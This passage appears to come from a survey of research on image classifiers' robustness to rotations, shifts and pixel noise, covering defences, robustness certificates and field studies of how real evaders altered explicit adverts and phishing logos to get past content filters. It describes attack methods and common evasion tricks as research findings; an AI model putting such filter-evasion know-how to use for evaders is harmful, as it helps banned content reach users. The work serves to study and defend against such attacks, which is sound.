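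A linear classifier that may use the dot's position can place its boundary halfway between the two pictures. An attacker then needs a change of $\ell_2$ size 1 to reach the boundary, which amounts to erasing the dot. Now require the classifier to give the same answer wherever a wrap-around shift puts the dot. The best such classifier weights every pixel equally, and the only information it can use is the sum of the pixels, which is $+1$ for a white dot and $-1$ for a black one. To reach the boundary, the attacker can subtract $1/d$ from every pixel. The size of that change is

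$$\sqrt{d \times \left(\tfrac{1}{d}\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, this is 1/32, or about 0.001 per pixel. Nobody would notice that change, and the dot is still plainly white, but any further darkening changes the label. Singla and colleagues proved that the same boundaries arise in certain infinitely wide two-layer networks, and real networks trained on the two pictures followed the $1/\sqrt{d}$ pattern closely.

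Their cleanest experiment on real data used MNIST networks that differed only in the amount of wrap-around padding at the borders. Under a random shift, the network kept its answer for 18% of images with no padding and 98% with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise.

The pattern also appeared in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, the predictions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, stayed the same under shifts only 35% of the time, compared with more than 75% for several residual networks. AlexNet was less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the noise grew. On ImageNet, two vision transformers were less stable under shifts but more robust to noise than two residual networks. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other ways, and Singla and colleagues acknowledge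 having no firm theoretical basis for ranking them by invariance.

There may be a similar trade-off between resistance to rotations and resistance to pixel noise. In 2021, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, trained networks on random rotations over wider and wider ranges, up to 180° either way. As the networks became more stable under random rotation, they became less robust to $\ell_\infty$ noise. When they were instead trained on stronger and stronger noise, they became less stable under random rotations and shifts. The researchers report this pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

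They also proved a trade-off for data with one strong feature and many weak ones. Unlike in Tramèr and Boneh's model, the spatial change is random and leaves the strong feature where it is. Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature points to the right label. If a classifier's accuracy under noise is at least $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is now just a small error rate, its accuracy under random spatial changes is at most

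$$\frac{\eta\,p}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, a classifier that is 95% accurate under noise can be at most 45% accurate under the spatial changes. But the theorem only rules out accuracies above $p$ on both, so a classifier can still do well on both. One that uses only the strong feature is 90% accurate on each, as long as the noise is too small to reverse that feature.

Spatial stability also does not always fall. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures, noise training lowered accuracy by 12 points on unaltered images but by less than three points under one random transformation. Kamath and colleagues used much larger rotations and counted changed answers instead of errors, which may account for the difference. They also found that a network can recover some of the balance between resistance to noise and resistance to spatial changes. Training on one kind of change and then the other made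 the network forget the first. Adding noise to randomly transformed images and gradually making both changes harder worked better.

#### A 2025 study with the opposite result

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that rotation-equivariant networks resist pixel noise better than ordinary networks, even without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network was 2.49% accurate under projected gradient descent with noise of 0.01. Adding a rotation-equivariant branch raised accuracy to 24.72%, and also adding a branch for changes of scale raised it to 29.62%.

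On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network made entirely of rotation-equivariant layers kept 52.37% accuracy at a noise level of 0.03, just below the usual limit of 8/255, while an ordinary network with adversarial training kept 54.0%. Coming this close to adversarial training without training on any attacked images would be remarkable. Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0.0% accuracy at about half that noise level.

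The robustness figures come from projected gradient descent and a one-step version of it. Both attacks rely on gradients, so gradient masking could inflate the figures, as it did for the noise-trained MNIST network under $\ell_2$ attacks. Testing with a gradient-free attack such as the Boundary Attack could distinguish masking from real robustness.

The gains were also inconsistent. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, fog and other corruptions, the ordinary network averaged 7.28% accuracy under an attack with noise of 0.01. The network with a rotation branch reached 13.59%, but the three other equivariant designs scored about 3%, including the one with rotation and scale branches that had done best on uncorrupted images.

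The study's theory also leaves the question open. One of its theorems shows that rotating a picture does not change the size of the gradient in a rotation-equivariant network. The network is therefore equally robust on every rotated copy of a picture, but that robustness could be high or low. Kamath and colleagues similarly observe that an invariant classifier's worst failure rate under noise must be the same on original and transformed data, and they then report a loss of robustness.

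#### When invariance helps and when it hurts

The effect may depend on the data. Singla and colleagues trained a fully connected network, which has no built-in shift invariance, and a shift-invariant convolutional network on two artificial datasets with 50 examples per class. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ change needed to fool each network, so a higher value means the network is more robust.

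| Data | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Pure waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shift invariance cut the network's robustness to less than a third on random patterns and about doubled it on waves. Shifting a random pattern produces an almost entirely new pattern, so the shifted copies of both classes spread out in every direction and the classes end up close together. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency, which were already in the data. Further tests suggested that the distance between the classes matters more than the number of directions their examples fill.

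Photographs presumably fall somewhere between random patterns and pure waves, so neither result applies to them directly. For digits, the padding experiment is the best evidence that invariance reduces resistance to pixel noise, because it changed almost nothing except the degree of invariance. For photographs, the evidence for this comes mostly from comparing quite different networks or from varying the training images, and the evidence that invariance increases resistance comes from small networks tested only with gradient attacks.

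## Experiments with defences, and certificates of robustness

Training against pixel noise does little against rotations and shifts, so researchers have built defences that use rotations and shifts. The best of these raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3% to 82%, but on ImageNet only from 31% to 56%. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used networks that are now old. Their figures also come from searches, which can miss failures. Much of the recent work concerns certificates, which are proofs that no failure exists within a given range.

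### Random rotations and shifts in training

The simplest defence is augmentation, which means randomly rotating and shifting each picture every time the model trains on it. This adds almost no training time. Engstrom and colleagues trained some models on the attack's own range (30° and about 10% of the picture's size) and others on a wider range (40° and slightly larger shifts). They tested all of them on the attack's range. The table gives grid accuracy, including results for worst-of-10 training, which the next part explains.

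| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Random, attack's range | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Random, wider range | 96.95% | 61.69% | 33.86% |
| Worst-of-10, attack's range | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |

Augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST and helps a lot on CIFAR-10, but it hardly changes the result on ImageNet. It also lowers the ImageNet model's accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points.

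The gain of 1.5 points may be small because the new transformations replaced the random crops, so the network gained practice with rotations but lost the benefit of cropping. Under the grid of shifts alone, augmentation lowered the ImageNet model's accuracy from 60.42% to 45.72%, almost the same as the 45.17% of the model trained without random crops. Compared with the model trained without crops, augmentation nearly doubled grid accuracy, from 16.52% to 32.90%. This evidence is only circumstantial, but the small gain may understate what random rotations can do for large photographs.

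A weak test makes augmentation look better than it is. The augmented CIFAR-10 model was 79.92% accurate against ten random tries, 21 points higher than its accuracy against a grid search.

The protection also depends partly on how the software fills the gaps at the edges. In a separate run, a CIFAR-10 model trained with black filling reached a grid accuracy of 59.87% with black filling but only 40.55% with mirrored edges. Alternating between the two fillings during training lowered the first figure to 56.95% but raised the second to 52.60%.

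### Training on the worst of ten

Adversarial training needs an attack that is both strong and fast. Grid search would multiply the training time by hundreds, and gradient ascent gets stuck at low local maxima of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues therefore used worst-of-10, which applies ten random transformations to each training picture, runs the network on all ten results and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

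Worst-of-10 training beat random augmentation by ten points on CIFAR-10 and by 20 on ImageNet. The ImageNet model was also about as accurate on unaltered pictures as the standard model (76.14% compared with 75.96%). The large gain is plausibly because most random transformations of an ImageNet picture don't fool the network. Ordinary augmentation therefore trains mostly on pictures that the network already gets right, while worst-of-10 selects harder ones.

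The evolution strategy described earlier is a poor attack when it starts afresh on each picture. Barbany Mayor tried to improve it during training by storing the worst transformation found so far for each picture and resuming the search from there on the next pass through the data. On MNIST, with 50 tries per picture, this gave a grid accuracy of 90.08%, compared with 87.16% for worst-of-10 training, but training took about five times as long. With ten tries per picture it gave 86.24%, slightly less than worst-of-10. The gain may therefore come from the extra tries rather than the stored transformations. The experiment didn't include worst-of-50 training, which could have settled this.

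Ten tries are also too few when the attacker can vary more parameters. When Barbany Mayor added shearing and separate scaling of width and height, the worst-of-10 model kept 75.91% accuracy under ten random tries but only 39.58% under 100.

### Voting over random transformations

A classifier does much better on a random transformation than on the worst one. Engstrom and colleagues used this gap to build a defence that requires no retraining. The program makes several copies of each picture, randomly rotates each copy by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of its size. It then classifies every copy and returns the most common label. This requires one run of the network per copy. Each cell of the table gives grid accuracy without voting and then with it.

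| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% → 18.80% | 2.82% → 7.85% | 31.42% → 40.21% |
| Random, attack's range | 95.79% → 95.32% | 58.90% → 69.65% | 32.90% → 44.46% |
| Random, wider range | 96.95% → 97.65% | 61.69% → 76.54% | 33.86% → 46.98% |
| Worst-of-10, attack's range | 97.32% → 96.95% | 69.17% → 77.33% | 52.76% → 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.88% → 98.47% | 71.15% → 81.52% | 50.23% → 56.23% |

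Voting helped every model on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST it hurt the standard model and both models trained on the attack's range, but helped both models trained on the wider range.

The likely explanation is that voting moves some pictures outside the range the network was trained on. If the attacker rotates a digit by 30° and the vote adds up to 15° more, the network may have to classify a digit rotated by 45°. When a digit is already at the limit, roughly half its copies will be rotated further, and a network that wasn't trained on such digits will misclassify many of them. On CIFAR-10, too, the best result, 81.52%, required training on the wider range, compared with 77.33% for the model trained on the attack's range.

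Voting also affected accuracy on unaltered pictures, lowering the standard CIFAR-10 model's from 92.62% to 80.37% but raising the wider-range worst-of-10 model's from 91.00% to 93.40%. It therefore works better alongside training on rotations than in place of it.

An attacker may also get past a random vote by resubmitting a borderline picture, because its label can change if the program draws new transformations for each submission. A single pass through the grid doesn't measure this risk.

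### Penalising changed answers

Worst-of-10 training only pushes the network towards the right label on the transformed copy. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for treating the copy differently from the original. The training program then minimises

$$L\big(f(x'),\,y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x'),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the transformed copy, $y$ the right label and $f$ the network. $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. One choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The penalty is zero only if the network is equally confident in every class for both pictures. The table gives grid accuracy with this choice.

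| Transformed copies | Penalty | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 82.60% | 58.29% |
| Random | Yes | 90.92% | 73.22% |
| Worst-of-10 | No | 90.35% | 71.17% |
| Worst-of-10 | Yes | 92.71% | 77.47% |

With random copies, the penalty raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by 15 points. This combination needs little compute, yet it did better than worst-of-10 training without a penalty and slightly better than the specially designed G-ResNet44, which reached 72%. With worst-of-10 copies, the penalty removed 22% of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, a version that used squared distance raised grid accuracy from 38.21% to 49.30%.

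In one version, using 20 random transformations per picture instead of ten raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy only slightly, from 77.34% to 77.52%, and roughly tripled the training time. Choosing the copies with five steps of gradient ascent gave the highest result in the main comparison, 78.93%.

Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its grid accuracy on the test pictures, which slightly inflates their results. But the penalty helped over a wide range of $\lambda$ values, and its gains were far larger than the differences between training runs.

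They also proved that a classifier can be robust to rotations and shifts without losing accuracy on ordinary pictures, provided that every picture belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions and all the pictures in a set have the same correct label. One answer is then right for the whole set, so with unlimited data, a classifier that is as accurate as possible under the worst transformation is also as accurate as possible on ordinary pictures. The argument doesn't apply to pixel noise, because one picture can lie within reach of two originals with different labels.

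On SVHN, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 95.48% with standard training to 96.13% with worst-of-10 and the penalty. House numbers in that dataset appear at various angles, so training on rotated pictures also helps with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.11% to 90.41%. The drop is consistent with the theorem, which assumes unlimited data.

An alternative is to straighten the picture before classifying it. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, a second network estimated the rotation and shift so that the program could undo them. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 84.31%, the highest in the study, but that test used the original picture and the attacker's true angle and shifts, which a real defender doesn't have. The program subtracted the estimate from the true values and then transformed the original picture once. When it corrected the already transformed picture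 instead, grid accuracy was 42.84%. Transforming a picture twice removes more of its edges and blurs it more.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses a method related to the penalty. It trains a network so that the parts of the picture that determine its answer stay the same under geometric transformations. In one example, the original network labels a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker, while the retrained network still recognises the can.

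### Selecting the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged and control which part of the picture it receives. For a picture 224 pixels square, their method works like this:

1. Compute a score for every crop 140 pixels square, using only the pixels inside the crop. There are 85 × 85 = 7,225 such crops.
2. Select the crop with the highest score.
3. Run the network on that crop alone.

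If the camera moves by one pixel, nearly all the old crops still exist in the new picture, shifted by one pixel. Their pixels are the same, so their scores are too. As long as the same crop is chosen, the network receives exactly the same input and returns the same answer, even if that crop is not well centred on the object.

Even a scoring rule that knows nothing about objects will therefore do. One version multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the results and keeps the remainder after a division. Suppose such a rule makes every position equally likely to win. For a picture of width $n$, crops of width $k$ and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the shifted pictures contain $(n-k+1+2\Delta)^2$ different crops between them, and $(n-k+1-2\Delta)^2$ of those appear in every shifted picture. If the overall winner is one of the crops that always appear, the attacker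 fails. The chance of this is

$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and $\Delta = 1$, the guarantee is $(83/87)^2 \approx 91\%$. It drops to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. The guarantee is an average over pictures, and it holds only to the extent that the scoring rule behaves like a random one.

The table compares four models without and with crop selection, using the random scoring rule. The last two columns give the share of pictures whose label changed under at least one allowed shift.

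| Model | Accuracy | Changes, 1 pixel | Changes, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% → 82.7% | 7% → 1% | 16% → 10% |
| open-CLIP | 69.3% → 67.8% | 15% → 2% | 35% → 16% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% → 78.1% | 6% → 2% | 14% → 14% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% → 73.3% | 10% → 2% | 25% → 17% |

The results are better than the guarantee because a network often gives two different crops the same label. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points for DINOv2 and open-CLIP but by five for the ConvNeXt models. Larger crops would reduce accuracy less but give a weaker guarantee. For instance, selecting crops of the usual 224 pixels from a picture of 256 should not reduce accuracy, but the formula guarantees only 78% for one-pixel shifts.

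If the method also considers crops that wrap around the edges, an image contains the same crops after any whole-pixel wrap-around shift. The answer therefore never changes under these shifts, and DINOv2 kept 83.9% accuracy. This guarantee does not extend to rotations or half-pixel shifts, which blend neighbouring pixels and so leave no crop unchanged.

### How a certificate differs from a failed search

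For rotations, all the results above come from searches, and even the 7,500-point grid that Yang and colleagues tried leaves gaps between its angles.

A certificate proves that a classifier labels a picture correctly at every angle in a range, such as −10° to 10°, including untested angles. The certified rate is the share of test pictures for which such a proof succeeds. It can be lower than the true rate because a proof may fail for a picture that is safe. Grid accuracy can be higher than the true rate because it tests only some angles. For the same network and range, the true rate therefore lies between the two.

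The main difficulty is bounding what happens between the sampled angles. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how an earlier tool called DeepG does this:

1. Split the range into short intervals, for example 1° wide. Rotate the picture to several angles within each interval and record the brightness of every pixel.
2. For each pixel, draw a straight line that lies below all the recorded values and another that lies above them.
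3. Calculate how far the true brightness could stray outside the two lines between samples, and move the lines apart by that amount.
4. Pass the resulting bands through the network layer by layer, to find the lowest and highest score that each class could get.
5. Certify the interval if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

Step 3 uses a limit $K$ on how fast the gap between a pixel's brightness and its line can change. If the gap at the middle of an interval of width $w$ is $r$, the gap anywhere in the interval is at least

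$$r - \frac{K\,w}{2}.$$

Suppose the brightness is 0.02 above the lower line at the middle of a 1° interval, and this gap changes by at most 0.1 per degree. Over the half degree to either end, the gap could shrink by 0.05. The brightness could then fall $0.05 - 0.02 = 0.03$ below the line, so the tool moves the line down by 0.03. If the tool instead checks ten pieces of 0.1°, and the gap is 0.02 in the middle of each, the brightness stays at least $0.02 - 0.005 = 0.015$ above the line, so the line doesn't need to move.

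### Certified rates

DeepG is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel. Cohen and colleagues replaced these problems with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their tool, Super-DeepG, certified the same share of pictures as DeepG in the three cases in the table where both ran. Each row uses the first 100 test pictures, and the times are per picture.

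| Dataset and change | Unaltered accuracy | Certified | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |
| TinyImageNet, rotation up to 5° | – | 18% | – | 3.7 s |

On MNIST, the tools certified every digit that the network classified correctly, over the full range of rotation angles that Engstrom and colleagues searched. On CIFAR-10, the range is a third as wide and the network is less accurate. On TinyImageNet, the certified rate is low even for 5°, though that network was not trained to resist geometric changes.

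A low certified rate can result from a loose proof as much as from a weak network. On the same CIFAR-10 network and range, an older tool called FGV never certified more than 23% of the pictures, while Super-DeepG certified 65%. Super-DeepG itself certified only 86% of the MNIST digits when Cohen and colleagues used intervals of 6° instead of 1°. FGV works much better on networks trained to suit it. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, which had 80% accuracy on unaltered pictures, both tools certified about 63% of the 10,000 test pictures for rotations of up to 10°.

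These certificates cover rotations or shifts, but not the two together. The combined attack does the most damage in searches and is also the hardest to rule out by proof. The MNIST certificates use 60 intervals of 1° for rotations and steps of 0.2 pixels for shifts. Covering 30° and three pixels in each direction at the same resolution would take $60 \times 30 \times 30 = 54{,}000$ boxes per picture, and each box would have looser bounds because three parameters vary at once.

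*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the approach to the distortion of a flat scene when the camera moves. The tested network, which had no robustness training, decides whether a runway is visible. The method certified 16% of test pictures for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. Here too, the figures reflect both the network's weakness and the looseness of the bounds. Filling gaps with copied image content gave better robustness than black borders, which matches the sensitivity to borders in the earlier augmentation experiments.

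### Randomised smoothing over angles and shifts

Bounding every layer becomes harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. In its usual form, the program adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label, much as in the voting defence. The difference is that a theorem turns the vote into a guarantee. As Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a true share of at least $p$, the label cannot change within a distance of

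$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

For spatial attacks, the program draws random angles or shifts instead of pixel noise. Suppose it rotates a picture 100 times by random angles with $\sigma = 10°$, and the network classifies it as "cat" every time. With 99.9% confidence, the true share of "cat" results is at least 93.3%. The formula then certifies rotations of up to $10° \times 1.5 = 15°$. To certify 30° with the same $\sigma$, the program would need about 5,100 results, all of them "cat".

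That calculation assumes that two rotations in a row equal one larger rotation. This is only approximately true for real pictures, because each rotation blends the pixels again and pushes some of them out of the frame. A valid certificate for rotations must include a margin for this error, which doesn't occur with wrap-around shifts by whole pixels.

*TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, introduced a general framework for certificates of this kind. It reports results that clearly outperform earlier methods or set the first baseline.

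Smoothing has three drawbacks compared with DeepG's approach. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original network, it has a small chance of being wrong, and every decision requires many runs of the network. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time required the method's main weakness. Cohen and colleagues, who want to verify runway detection for aircraft, rejected smoothing because they need a guarantee with no chance of error.

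Certificates for rotations and shifts also don't cover other natural changes. Niazi and colleagues therefore shape the smoothing noise using the differences between a picture and its 500 nearest neighbours in the training data. When classifying whether faces were smiling, their method certified 92% of 100 pictures at a noise setting where ordinary smoothing certified 45%. The certified regions differ in size, because the new method adds little noise in directions where similar pictures hardly differ. Its guarantee covers combinations of the differences found in the data, which may not include a given rotation.

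### Moving the picture to disrupt pixel noise

Rotations and shifts can also protect a model against pixel noise. Vision-language models usually cut a picture into patches, and an attacker tunes the noise to each pixel's position within its patch. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) found that a wrap-around shift of three pixels could restore the right answer on an attacked picture. A shift of 14 pixels, one patch width in the model they used, helped much less because every pixel kept its position within a patch.

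The defence blurs each picture lightly, then shifts, rotates or rescales it at random before the model receives it. It needs no retraining and no extra runs of the model. The table gives accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, with noise of up to 4/255. Each cell gives accuracy without the defence, then with it.

| Model | No attack | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6% → 45.8% | 10.9% → 42.4% |
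| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.1% → 66.9% | 4.4% → 56.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 76.5% → 74.9% | 18.3% → 67.2% |

Most of the defence's benefit came from moving the picture. On LLaVA, the spatial changes alone gave 40.4% accuracy under attack, and blurring alone gave 29.2%. The defence lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Some loss is expected because small shifts and rotations change these models' answers even without an attack.

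The attacker in these main tests didn't know about the defence and computed the noise for the undefended model. Chen and colleagues also tested an informed attacker, who averages the gradient over many random settings of the defence. This attack partly bypassed the defence. Accuracy generally fell further as the attacker sampled more settings, but it stayed higher than the undefended model's accuracy.

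## Observations of images that real evaders post

Researchers built every attack described so far. People who want a banned picture to stay online may work quite differently, because they don't have to hide the change from viewers, who only need to recognise the content and will put up with specks, stickers or a tilted frame. Field studies collect pictures that people posted and record how they had altered them. These studies can show what evaders choose to do, but they are much weaker than experiments at showing whether a given change caused a filter's mistake.

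### Obfuscated advertising on two Chinese platforms

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of such pictures. It covers adverts that use sexual pictures to draw people to apps, websites and other products. Between March and August 2018, the team collected about 4.04 million images from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, both of which ban explicit content. The team's detection tool, Malèna, identified 4,353 of the images, or about one in 930, as obfuscated sexual advertising.

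The tool exploits two constraints on the advertiser. An advert needs contact details, and enough of the picture has to stay visible to attract interest. Malèna works in four steps:

1. Convert the file to one or more still pictures, keeping every frame of an animation if the frames differ a lot.
2. Look for text or a QR code, and discard the picture if it has neither.
3. Find each person in the picture, trace their outline and run a classifier on that region alone. The outline marks which pixels belong to the person, so changes elsewhere in the picture matter less.
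4. Run four existing image safety filters on the picture, and keep it only if at least one of them fails to flag it.

On 500 hand-labelled pictures, half of them obfuscated adverts, Malèna detected 212 of the 250 adverts and wrongly flagged 21 of the other 250 pictures. That false-alarm rate of about 8% can't have held for the whole collection of four million pictures, because it would have produced more than 300,000 false detections, and the tool flagged only 4,353 pictures. The share of errors among those 4,353 is therefore hard to estimate, though Yuan and colleagues describe more than 4,000 as confirmed.

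### What the advertisers changed

Yuan and colleagues sorted the changes into seven kinds.

| Change | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Altered colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added surface texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 46 | about 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers often combined tricks, and 816 pictures had at least three kinds of change. "Noise" here means visible random speckle, unlike the faint, calculated noise in most research.

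Rotation appears in a quarter of the pictures, so evaders do use at least one kind of spatial change. The count doesn't separate slight tilts from large turns, and there is no category for shifts. That absence is only weak evidence that nobody uses shifts, because an observer without the original can't tell that someone has trimmed a few pixels from one edge. A small rotation followed by a trim looks like a photograph taken with an unsteady hand. Field studies can therefore hardly detect the subtle form of the rotation-translation attack.

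The shares are also percentages of pictures, not of people, so one large campaign can shift them. Yuan and colleagues grouped pictures that advertised the same contact or reused the same explicit content, and the three largest groups contain 2,458 of the 4,353 pictures. In the largest campaign, 1,238 pictures were versions of a single image. Yuan and colleagues list noise, blur and covering among the changes made in that campaign, but they don't mention rotation. If none of those 1,238 pictures was rotated, rotation's share of the rest would be about 35%, ten points higher than its share of the full set.

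The table would also leave out any trick that fooled none of the four filters, because every picture had got past at least one of them. Malèna also had to detect both the text and the person in the altered picture. In the test it missed 38 adverts, 26 of them because it didn't detect their text. If rotation makes text or people harder to detect, the true share of rotated adverts is higher than 24.9%.

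The four filters each caught between 28% and 40% of the pictures, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures understate how well the filters detected obfuscated adverts in general, because the sample excludes every advert that all four caught.

The study covers one type of content on two platforms in a country with strict rules on explicit pictures. Yuan and colleagues think the rules encourage obfuscation, since platforms there regularly remove unobfuscated pictures. In a small check on Twitter, they found six obfuscated explicit adverts among 80,000 images, a rate about 14 times lower than in the main study.

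### The search for optimised noise

Yuan and colleagues also checked their collection for the attack most common in academic work, a clean-looking picture with noise too faint to notice. They looked for high-quality pictures that had got past all four filters and found none.

That result would mean little if such noise also fooled Malèna, so Yuan and colleagues tested it on 200 examples generated with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong first-order attack that looks for very small changes. They targeted the only one of the four filters whose model was public. That filter passed all 200 pictures, but Malèna flagged 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks rather than gradient descent.

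The check is fair in that no advertiser in 2018 could have tuned noise against Malèna. But the search has a gap, because it covered only pictures that passed all four filters. Noise tuned to one network often fails on another, as Malèna's 196 detections illustrate. If an advertiser had tuned a picture's noise to the platform's own filter, one of the other three might well have caught it, and the search would then have excluded the picture.

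### Large rotations on two older filters

In a side test, Yuan and colleagues applied five of the changes, at four settings each, to 250 unaltered explicit pictures and ran the results through two of the filters, one commercial and one open-source. Rotating a picture by 90 or 180 degrees hardly lowered the filters' scores, but diagonal rotations clearly lowered them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training images included few pictures at diagonal angles.

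This is plausible, since people often upload photographs sideways, but the test doesn't isolate the cause. A right-angle turn moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's place and leaves the frame full. A diagonal turn requires blending and disturbs the edges. If a square picture turns by 45° inside a frame of the same size, the part that remains is a regular octagon with an area of

$$2(\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 0.83$$

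of the original, so 17% of the picture is lost and filler takes its place. If the software enlarges the frame to keep everything, the picture fills only half of it, and the people in it look smaller to the filter. Either effect could lower the scores even for a filter trained on pictures at every angle.

Every rotation in the test was larger than the 30° limit that Engstrom and colleagues set. The results are also old, since the open-source filter dates from 2017 and the study from 2019. The test used fixed angles and didn't search for the worst one for each picture. The test is evidence that large diagonal rotations once worked, but it isn't direct evidence about the small rotations that fool benchmark classifiers.

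### Evidence from security companies

The absence of optimised noise fits a broader argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a paper by academics and people who worked on security at companies including Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

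Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites, fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing samples and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest, and the paper's website provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which use tricks that had been known for decades.

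The sample is somewhat biased towards this conclusion because it consists of pages near the detector's decision boundary, where the model was uncertain. A gradient attack could push a page so far past that boundary that the detector would classify it as harmless with high confidence, and no expert would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

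Their explanation is that an attacker uses whichever working method takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the query count left out people's time, a large part of what the attacks required.

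By the same reasoning, gradient-free search has limits. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The result combines several layers and arrives with a delay. Under those conditions, a grid search with 775 queries per picture would be slow and conspicuous, while ten tries might pass for ordinary use. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) similarly found that research on attacks without access to the model's weights often assumes more queries than real systems allow.

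Industry participants at a 2022 seminar told researchers, "Real attackers guess." Evidence that evaders avoid gradients therefore does not show that they search systematically instead.

No clear counterexample has appeared since, at least in this literature. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites the 2023 finding by Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of any concrete case, and adds no new field data.

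### Altered logos on phishing pages

A much larger phishing study contains a possible hint of calculated changes. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on 451,514 screenshots of real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. Most of the detectors recognise a brand's logo and then check whether the page's address belongs to that brand.

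The team reviewed 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, 60% of the missed pages differed visibly from the detector's reference pictures. The logo had moved on about 4% of the missed pages and had changed size or proportions on fewer than 1%. The team lists rotation as a trick but gives no count for it. Many of the differences may not be deliberate. The most common visible difference, on 11% of the pages, was a logo missing from the detector's reference list, which could be an old version that the phisher had copied.

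The remaining pages had logos that closely resembled the real ones, and many scored not far below the detector's threshold for a match. Ji and colleagues write that this could indicate deliberate manipulation. The scores are weak evidence of that, because every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and a slightly inaccurate copy would score not far below it without any optimisation.

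Ji and colleagues also made their own altered logos, on pages that came from 110 brands and had fake web addresses. They ran two research detectors on these pages, and the table gives the share that each detector flagged.

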